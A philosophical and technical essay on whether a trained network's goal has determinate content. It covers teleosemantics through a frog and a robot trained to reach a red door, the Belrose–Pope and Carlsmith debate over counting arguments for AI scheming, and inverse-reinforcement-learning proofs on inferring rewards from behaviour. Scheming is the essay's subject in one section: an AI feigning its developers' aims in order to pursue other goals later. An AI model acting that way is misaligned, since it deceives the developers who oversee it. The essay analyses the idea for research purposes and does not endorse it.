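A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. On the most common philosophical account of functions, this is because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts exist today, while the thumping was a side effect. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. *Teleosemantics*, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, explains mental content in the same way. A mental state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track or bring about.

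The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it allows for mistakes. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state were simply about whatever causes it, this one would be about cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake. Teleosemantics can treat the state as having the function of tracking cats and failing to perform it in this case.

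Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which steer them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud they need. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case the magnets have given a false signal if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's solution was to require learning, because a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed set of cues that its state could be about instead.

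Ruth Millikan argues that what a representation means depends on whatever uses it. A beaver warns others by slapping the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger even if some splashes are false alarms. Karen Neander instead explains meaning by what causes the representation. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever evolution selected the perceptual system to respond to, and evolution cannot select for a sensitivity that no earlier system had.

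Most of this work concerns belief-like states, but David Papineau's version starts from desires. He says a desire is for the effect that led past selection to favour it. For a learned desire, this is the outcome that rewarded the learner. Critics ask how the theory handles new desires that may never have brought anyone a reward, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that a new desire gets its content from the familiar concepts that make it up. The robot's goal is simple enough to avoid this difficulty, and the engineers have a complete record of its rewards.

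### Whether training counts as selection

Engineers usually set a network's weights by *gradient descent*, which calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. But several teleosemanticists count learning within one lifetime as selection, and Justin Garson argues that a process can qualify if it retains some things and discards others, even if nothing reproduces.

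Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection. On their account, the function of a set of weights depends on how those weights helped to reduce the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses a related standard from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, under which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the same behaviour in the past.

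It is less clear what training selects a language model for. In the first and longest stage, the model only predicts missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says it is hard to see how this could give a model functions that concern the world and not just text. The robot does not raise this problem, because its rewards depended on where it went. The paper reports some exceptions suggested by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. For example, a model that has seen enough records of a game may have learned what counts as a correct move. A model might also acquire a function temporarily when a prompt gives it a task and a worked example.

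### The frog and the red door

A frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark thing it sees moving. In a pond these things are often flies, which the frog eats. We can ask whether the brain state that triggers the tongue is about flies, food, or small, dark, moving things.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine what a frog's perceptual state represents. If all the flies around a frog, and nothing else there, look like small, moving black dots, then snapping at flies and snapping at black dots bring in the same meals, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because nothing seems to stop the content from being "fly or black dot".

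The difficulty remains even if some black dots are not flies. In the frog's ancestors, the state responded to dark moving things. This helped them catch flies, and the nutrients from the flies helped them reproduce. Selection favoured the state for its part in this whole chain, and each link is a candidate for the state's content.

Each time the robot earned a reward at the door, it had also reached something red and the north end of the corridor, so gradient descent reinforced all three equally.

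Teleosemanticists reply that a history of selection contains more than a list of successes. Neander points out that a frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but have never responded to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected them for detecting food. Millikan answers that the frog gets fed only if its tongue catches food, whatever the food looks like. Manolo Martínez favours the natural kind that explains why the other properties occur together, which in this case is the fly. None of the three discusses the robot, but the last column below extends their answers to it.

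| Theory | What the frog's state is about | What the robot's goal would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Whatever made arriving pay, such as entering the doorway with the sensor |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Red things, if the network responds to red but not to doors or position |
| Martínez | A fly | Perhaps this door, which explains why redness, shape and place went together |

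Neander objects that Millikan's theory makes the frog's state about uninfected food with no crow nearby, since an infected fly, or a fly with a crow next to it, did not help the frog's ancestors. Her own theory risks making the state about a pattern of light on the frog's retina, since the frog responds to a moving dot only by responding to that pattern. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same problem for a network that recognizes dogs. The dog, the light it reflects and the image formed by that light all lie on the causal path to the network's response, and it is unclear why one of them rather than another should be the content.

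Neander's solution is that the frog's visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. This might help with the case of the red filter that stops the robot. If training strengthened the robot's response to red images because this was how it responded to a red surface, then its goal concerns red surfaces, and stopping because of the filter is a mistake. Critics doubt that Neander can add this principle without giving up her basic idea that a state represents what it is supposed to respond to.

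### When history gives an answer that does not predict behaviour

Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu to show what can go wrong when a theory uses selection to explain what a brain state is about. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state is about the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible, because the kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag among a crowd of snorf.

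Millikan accepts the implication. Carolyn Price defends it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a wish to see red, unlike a wish to avoid snorf, explains why the kimu would approach the flag.

The robot could be in the same position. The sensor in the doorway did not respond to colour, so the robot would still have received its reward on arrival if the door had been blue during training. Entering the doorway caused the reward, and the redness just happened to be there. This causal fact is part of the training history, but the record of successful runs leaves it out. On Papineau's theory or Millikan's, it is a reason to say that the robot's goal concerns the doorway or the reward, but not red things. But if the network steers only by colour, the robot will still drive to a red crate.

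An engineer who rewarded redness instead would have produced a second robot with the same weights. Under a theory that assigns goals by what caused the reward, the first robot may still want to reach a doorway and the second to reach red things. This answer might be correct, but it would not help anyone predict where either robot will go.

A third robot might have the same weights by pure chance. It would resemble Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson that forms when particles happen to collide. Standard teleosemantic theories imply that Swampman has no beliefs or desires because his brain states have no history of selection, and the robot would have no goal for the same reason. Many people find this hard to accept. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what mental states are in the actual world, where nothing like Swampman exists. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by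 tying functions to what would help an organism's fitness, whatever its history, but it isn't obvious what would count as fitness for a robot.

### Accepting that simple states are indeterminate

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that the indeterminacy philosophers have been trying to eliminate isn't a problem. On this view, the frog's state really is indeterminate between flies, food and small dark moving things, and a theory that implies this is correct on that point.

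Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, pointed out that any record of how someone has used a word fits endlessly many rules for using it in future. If nothing favoured one rule over another, this indeterminacy would leave words with no meaning at all. Bergman compares the frog's state to a vague word, whose indeterminacy is milder. It may be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but a man with a full head of hair certainly isn't, and we communicate well enough with the word. Teleosemantics similarly limits what the frog's state can be about to conditions that help explain why the state was useful. Pellets from an air gun also make the frog snap, but they never fed its ancestors, so the state isn't about pellets.

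Selection history similarly limits the robot's goal. Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set includes "this door, and otherwise the top of the nearest hill", because the goal fits everything that happened in training. But hills had nothing to do with any reward the robot received. If content comes from what explains past success, this goal and countless others like it are excluded, and only a handful of candidates remain. This limits only what the goal is about, so the robot might still drive uphill in a place without doors.

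Bergman's positive argument starts from the disagreement between philosophers such as Neander and Millikan, who disagree both about how to construct a theory and about what a good theory should say about the frog. The frog is more likely to be right if its state is about small dark things, but being right does it more good if the state is about food. Bergman thinks the best explanation of the impasse is that the state has several contents, and that philosophers are only arguing about which of them deserves to be called its content. On this view, a complete description of the frog's state has to mention all its contents, whereas in Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius, either scale gives the whole truth. The disagreement is fairly weak evidence for the state having several contents, since people also disagree about questions that have a single answer.

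If all mental states were like the frog's, human thoughts would have no definite content either. Bergman argues that a state becomes more determinate when the system uses it in inference, and the argument has two steps:

- **How the system forms the state.** Suppose a frog learns to ignore dark dots that follow the pop of an air gun. If its state were about dark dots, the frog would now be failing to register some of them, and its learning would have made it worse. In fact it has become better at feeding itself, which suggests that the state was about food all along.
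- **How the system uses the state.** The frog's state has one use, so its content could be whatever makes that one response succeed. A person can use the belief that it is raining to choose a coat, cancel a picnic or bring in the washing. No single action determines what the belief is about, but rain is relevant to all of them.

A robot whose camera image directly controls its wheels resembles the ordinary frog. On Bergman's view, the robot's state that responds to the red door probably has several contents at once. Another robot might learn to recognize the door by its shape in the dark or by the creak of its hinges, and use the door's location both to deliver parcels and to find its charger. We would have much better reason to say that this robot's state is about the door. Bergman calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic" and leaves desires aside. To make a similar argument for goals,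 one would presumably look for one outcome that a system pursues by many different means.

### The case against goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think it is a mistake to look for the true content of a network's goal. They were responding to the worry that future AI systems will *scheme*, that is, pretend to share their developers' aims in order to pursue other ones later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* had discussed an argument that counts possible goals. A great many goals would give a system reason to scheme and score well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. The argument concludes that, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

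Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to the rest. Yet trained networks do generalize to unseen problems, so counting functions is a poor guide to what training produces.

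One might still defend counting goals but not functions by appealing to the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal. He has proposed that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only when they concern something fundamental that explains the other facts. If goals explain behaviour, it might be legitimate to count goals but not behaviours. This is why Belrose and Pope attack *goal realism*, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits, which different situations trigger, and that we talk of goals only to classify the resulting patterns.

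#### The goal slot

A goal realist might imagine a network with two separate parts, a general-purpose planner and a *goal slot* that specifies the planner's target. If someone replaced "door" with "window" in the slot, the same planner would immediately start planning how to reach windows.

Belrose and Pope argue that this arrangement is inefficient, so training is unlikely to produce it. Drawing on the researcher Beren Millidge, they say that a planner able to serve any goal has to store information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another, and that it can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. The robot can reach the red door by steering towards red, and its training wouldn't reward it for learning about windows or stairs. Engineers have also generally found that training a whole network for a task works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

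A commenter on the essay objected that a robot with a general ability to plan doesn't need to remember everything. A chess robot, for example, could plan its moves while ignoring the grain of the wooden board. Another critic noted that organisms are highly modular even though evolution shaped them as wholes. The argument that a goal slot uses too many resources is convincing for a small network with one job. It is less convincing for a language model that receives a new task with each prompt, because training rewards that model for the flexibility that takes up those resources.

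#### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital asks a language model $L$ for $N$ plans for an operation. A classifier $C$, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate:

$$p^* = \underset{p_1,\dots,p_N \,\sim\, L}{\arg\min}\; C(p_i)$$

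This system's choice depends partly on which plans the language model proposes, so the natural description, that the system wants to avoid lawsuits, is incomplete. If the model generates a plan to blackmail a patient only once in a million plans, the chance that such a plan appears among 100 proposals is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{100}$, or about 0.01 per cent. The system will nearly always choose an ordinary plan that looks a little safer than the others.

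Increasing $N$ gives the classifier more influence, but Belrose and Pope don't expect this to produce cunning ways of avoiding lawsuits. The classifier has learned simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past. Extremely low scores would go to plans that exploit these features, such as a plan for staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. A plan that included blackmail would score higher, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning would always lower the score.

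The example shows that "avoid lawsuits" is a bad description of the system's objective, but not that the system has no objective. The planner minimizes the classifier's score, just as Shannon's chess program maximizes a sum of piece values, whether or not that amounts to wanting checkmate. So the planner would recommend endless cleaning, even though a hospital that never operates would harm patients who need treatment. Whether a more capable system would also find dangerous plans with low scores depends on what its classifier has learned.

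#### Fodor's mistake, according to reductionists

Fodor used the frog to attack the theory of natural selection. He thought there had to be a fact about whether evolution produced frogs that aim at flies or frogs that aim at black dots, and that natural selection could not account for it. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope answer that Fodor was wrong to assume there is such a fact, because representations are always somewhat fuzzy. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is much easier than giving them a precise goal, and gradient descent has the same task.

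One can reject Fodor's argument without accepting reductionism. Neander and Millikan think the frog's state has a definite content and selection explains it, while Bergman accepts some indeterminacy but still grounds it in real facts about the frog's history. The words "likely to meet" also matter a great deal. The robot behaves perfectly in its training corridor, but the engineers are asking about its goal because they may want to use it elsewhere.

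### The case for goals that explain behaviour

On Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimizer searches for options that score well on an internal objective. If a network does this, changing the objective while leaving the search alone should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. A realist can argue that the objective would then be a cause of the behaviour, much as a chess engine's scoring function is a cause of its moves. Belrose and Pope reply that a real network's search method would have its own biases, so its behaviour would diverge further from what its objective rewards. But the objective could still be part of the explanation for the behaviour, alongside those biases.

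Carlsmith replied with the example of a person who buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there. She represents being in New York as her goal and understands how the ticket will help her get there. An account that treats her goal as only a summary of her behaviour seems to leave out how she came to buy the ticket. Carlsmith accepted that scheming would be a stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a weak sense. But he thought that a system that reasons strategically about explicit goals, as people do, has goals in a fairly strong sense.

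A commenter on the essay offered an example from chess. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player must exchange it for another piece, almost always a queen. Very occasionally a knight is better, perhaps because it gives check at once. Suppose you have watched a chess program play many games but have never seen it choose a knight. A long list of its habits, such as when it castles and when it takes a knight with a bishop, would give you no reason to expect a knight promotion. But if you assume that the program is trying to win, you will expect it to choose the knight when that is the best move.

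A program could in principle store an enormous table of moves and have no such ability. The commenter argued that networks tend to learn simple general patterns, and that "make the move that wins" is one of them. This is a good reason not to treat goals as mere labels added afterwards, since knowing the goal lets us predict something new. But reductionists also allow that a goal can compactly describe a pattern of behaviour, and Belrose and Pope later said they had not meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals. To show that the goal is prior to the behaviour, a realist would need to find something inside the program that makes its many habits serve the same end.

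The knight promotion also does little to settle what the program's goal is. The program could choose the knight whether its goal is to win, to checkmate the king, or to get a high score from its own evaluation network. The example supports the claim that the program is goal-directed more than it supports any claim about which goal it has.

### Counting possible goals

Later work in this dispute has mostly been about whether it makes sense to count goals at all. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than the triangle's sides. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through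 it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how to choose the chord.

The essay argues that a "space of possible goals" has the same defect, because it is only one of many ways to describe the complicated systems that training might produce. For example, if we give equal probability to the robot wanting this door, red things, the north end or reward, there is a 1/4 chance that it wants something red. If we then count red surfaces and red camera images separately, the chance rises to 2/5, although nothing about the robot has changed. The problem gets worse if some goals have no determinate content, because it is then unclear how many goals to count.

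Unlike Belrose and Pope, the essay's author thinks that counting can provide some evidence. In the discussion below the essay, a critic argued that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author compared this to counting possible DNA sequences. Very few of the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces intelligent animals with legs. The outcome depends on the selection process, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably selects for friendliness.

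Other defenders of counting arguments give simple goals more weight. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that this is itself a way of counting. Suppose every possible goal is a string of 30 bits. A goal that needs 10 of them leaves 20 free, so $2^{20}$ strings, or about a million, express it. A goal that needs 20 bits has only $2^{10}$ strings, or 1,024. Weighting by simplicity makes "this door, and otherwise the top of the nearest hill" much less likely than "this door". It does not settle whether "this door" is simpler than "red", because that depends on how the network encodes its inputs. For a robot with a colour camera and no compass, "red" may be very easy to express and "north" very hard.

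### What reductionism leaves open

If reductionism is right, there is no fact about a network's real goal beyond the facts about its behaviour and mechanism. Belrose and Pope put more weight on behaviour than on mechanism. They argue that a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible situation, and that any difference in goals without such a change would have no practical consequences. The two robots with identical weights but different reward histories would be a counterexample to the first claim if teleosemantics is correct. The second claim is still a fair reply for engineers who only want to know what the robots will do.

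People observe only a small part of how a system would behave across all possible situations. The robot in the training corridor may already be disposed to drive to red crates, even if it has never seen one. A reductionist can therefore agree that the engineers don't yet know the robot's goal and could be wrong about it.

Reductionism also doesn't make goals harmless. The commenter who proposed the chess example imagined a very powerful AI system that shares the frog's confusion between flies and black dots, and surrounds the sun with machinery to make more flies that are also black dots. Whether the system really wanted the flies or the dots would make no difference to anyone on Earth.

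Belrose and Pope claim that reductionism makes goals easy to predict. In their view, gradient descent teaches nearly all AI systems to imitate patterns in their training data, so if the data show behaviour that we would describe as pursuing a goal, the trained system will behave as if it were pursuing a similar one. But they acknowledge that the data may contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. In the robot's case, driving to the door, to something red and to the north end are all "similar" to what happened in training. There is some evidence that small changes to the training data can remove such ambiguities, since moving the coin in a few per cent of training levels was enough to correct the coin-game agent. But a goal realist could accept this evidence as easily as a reductionist could, because it concerns how networks generalize.

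## Proofs about what behaviour can and cannot reveal

Goal realists and reductionists both treat behaviour as evidence about goals, and several proofs show limits on what this evidence can establish. Most of them come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of finding a reward function that would explain a given policy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

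Researchers mostly use the method to work out what people or animals want, but the proofs apply equally to networks because they only concern how policies relate to rewards. Most of the proofs assume that the observer knows the complete policy, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

### Different rewards that lead to the same policy

The proofs describe an environment as a finite list of states and the probability that each action in one state leads to each of the others. The agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the return is $R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$ A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

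Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that describes every reward function that fits a policy $\pi$. If rewards depend only on the state, $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$. The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the expected return from each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected return from the next state is at least as high after the observed action as after any other action.

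A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. An agent indifferent to everything could still drive to the red door every time, so no experiment can rule out indifference. If a reward function meets the condition, it still does when multiplied by a positive number or when the same amount is added in every state. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting money in dollars or cents.

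*Potential shaping* produces rewards that look much less alike. To apply it, we choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, which must be 0 for any state that ends the run. We then replace $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the red-door robot's corridor has three states: the south end, the middle and the door, where the run ends. The reward $R$ is 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. We give the middle a potential of 4 and the other two states a potential of 0. The last two columns show the robot's return from each move if it acts optimally afterwards.

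| Move | $R$ | $R'$ | Return under $R$ | Return under $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South end: wait | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| South end: go to the middle | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle: go back | 0 | −4 | 0.25 | −3.75 |
| Middle: wait | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Middle: go to the door | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |

A robot that maximized $R'$ would still drive straight to the door, because every other option in the middle of the corridor is worse. Someone who saw only the $R'$ column, though, might say that the robot likes reaching the middle and hates the door.

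Shaping doesn't change the best policy because the penalty for leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it one step earlier. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route. In the table, shaping lowers every return from the middle by 4, so the ranking stays the same. This argument doesn't depend on the corridor's layout, and Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

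The argument depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, later rewards would count for more. A robot pursuing $R$ would still drive to the door, for a return of 0.9, but one pursuing the rewards in the $R'$ column would do better to wait at the south end forever, because the same trip would be worth $2 + 0.9\times(-3) = -0.7$.

### Which differences matter in a new environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these ambiguities by whether they matter for a given purpose. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same answer to our question. If we only want to know the best policy in the environment where we collected the data, most kinds of data are good enough.

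Ambiguity between reward functions can be harmless in one environment and serious in another. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and the robot is equally likely to end up on the left or right side of the doorway. One reward function gives 1 on either side. Another gives 3 on the left and −1 on the right, which also averages 1, so the same actions are optimal under both. The engineers then replace the floor, and the robot now ends up on the right nine times out of ten. The first function still gives 1 on average, but the second gives $0.1\times 3 + 0.9\times(-1) = -0.6$, so a robot that pursued the second would now avoid the door.

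Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the states $s'$ that might follow an action while keeping the average the same. They proved that it leaves an observer with almost no guarantees about any new environment in which some actions have different effects. For any reward function that fits the training environment, and any choice of average rewards for those actions in the new environment, some redistribution of the reward function produces those averages and still fits the training data. The proof requires rewards to depend on the state the agent reaches. If they depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible.

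As with Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goals, the rewards in states an optimal agent never visits can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its usual route.

### Choosing the environments

If an agent's behaviour in one environment leaves too many possible rewards, observing it in other environments can narrow them down. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove, covers the all-zero reward and changes to a reward's scale or zero point. *Experimental* unidentifiability covers rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environments tested so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

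In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ that lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, $y$ is rewarding too, and the distances give a rough estimate of its reward.

Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose what every action does can recover the whole reward function, apart from its scale and starting point. Their procedure has two stages:

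- **Finding the best and worst states.** The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state it prefers. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates for best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.
- **Measuring the states in between.** In each remaining state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

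For eight states, finding the best one takes three experiments and finding the worst takes three more. Another seven experiments, each halving the range of possible values for $\alpha$, measure all the other states to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Real experimenters can't make actions lead wherever they like, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the methods they tried got some square's value wrong by more than 5. They found it effective to choose further mazes that would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

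Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two environments can be enough if the agent sometimes chooses worse actions. They studied agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another. In a single environment, the rewards that fit its policy are those of the form

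$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $v$ can be any function of the state. With three states and two actions, there are six unknown rewards. The policy provides only three independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so three degrees of freedom remain. The terms containing $v$ are potential shaping again, averaged over the possible next states.

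A second environment with sufficiently different effects, or a second agent with the same rewards and a different discount factor, removes this freedom except for an unknown constant. Shaping is no longer a problem because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, whereas a shaped reward would also depend on where the action leads. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach, including to experts in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors.

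Engineers who have one trained robot can't easily use the second method. They could train another robot with a different discount factor, but it might learn a different goal. They can change the corridor, as in Amin and Singh's procedure, but then they have to assume the robot acts optimally in every corridor they build.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that the agent is rational. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $p$ is a *planner* and $R$ is a reward function. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

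Their theorem has two parts. First, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Second, for any planner $p$ and any policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The first part has a one-line proof: let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only from some reward function.

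This means we can learn nothing about the reward from behaviour alone. Testing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because $\pi$ already specifies what the agent would do in every state, and those states can include every corridor anyone could build.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy. Two of them use a reward function made from the policy itself, with $R_\pi(s,a)=1$ if $a$ is the action that the policy takes in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. For a robot that always drives north, they are:

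| Planner | Reward | What the pair would mean |
|---|---|---|
| $p_\pi$: outputs the policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The robot wants nothing and drives north by reflex |
| $p_g$: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$: 1 for driving north, 0 for anything else | The robot wants to drive north at every moment and succeeds |
| $-p_g$: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$: −1 for driving north, 0 for anything else | The robot hates driving north and always does what it hates most |

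We can reverse a more sensible explanation in the same way. If the robot's behaviour fits a competent planner that wants to reach the door, it also fits a robot that wants to avoid the door and is just as good at getting the result it wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and then helps them get it. If such a system inferred the reversed pair for the robot, it would try to keep the robot away from the door. They also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which measures failure by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the return obtained. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest possible, and the robot's behaviour cannot rule out that this is the robot's reward function.

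### Why simplicity does not settle it

The degenerate explanations look contrived, so one could try to exclude them by preferring simpler ones, much as Lewis preferred contents that involve natural properties. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* ($K$), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object being measured.

By this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any compatible pair $(p,R)$ contains enough information to produce the policy, since we only have to apply $p$ to $R$. The policy's shortest program can therefore be only slightly longer than the pair's. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes very little code. For the pair with zero reward, for example, we only need to add an instruction to ignore the reward. In symbols,

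$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. It follows that $K(p_\pi,0)$ exceeds the complexity of the simplest compatible pair by at most $c_1 + c_2$. Similar reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing a sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

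The size of these constants depends on the programming language. The result holds for any language that can express the basic steps briefly, though one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are extremely long. The result also holds under some other measures of simplicity. A limit on the reward's complexity alone still allows a reward of zero, and a limit on the planner's complexity alone still allows a greedy planner. Counting a program's running time as well as its length also makes little difference.

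Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

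This further argument may not apply to artificial systems. The shortest full description of what Shannon's chess program would do is probably its search and its scoring formula. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but no simpler. It would also be about as simple as the explanation that the program's goal is a low score and its search picks the worst move for that goal.

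### What normative assumptions add

People often agree about what others want and how rational those others are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, if we assume that an agent usually picks the better of two options, that rules out the reversed explanation.

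Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, infer from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

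They suggest that we could identify the correct explanation by examining Alice's algorithm. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if we know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. A neural network doesn't have labelled variables, so researchers would first have to find out what its internal activity represents.

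Engineers cannot justify a normative assumption about the robot just from the way they trained it. Training made actions more probable when they led to high returns, but this does not favour a competent planner over a perverse one, because a perverse planner with a reversed goal produces the same actions and therefore earns the same returns. The training record shows that the robot's policy was good at earning reward, but not how the policy divides into a planner and a goal. The engineers are in a better position if they wrote part of the planner themselves. For example, Stockfish's developers know that its search looks for high scores because they can read the code.

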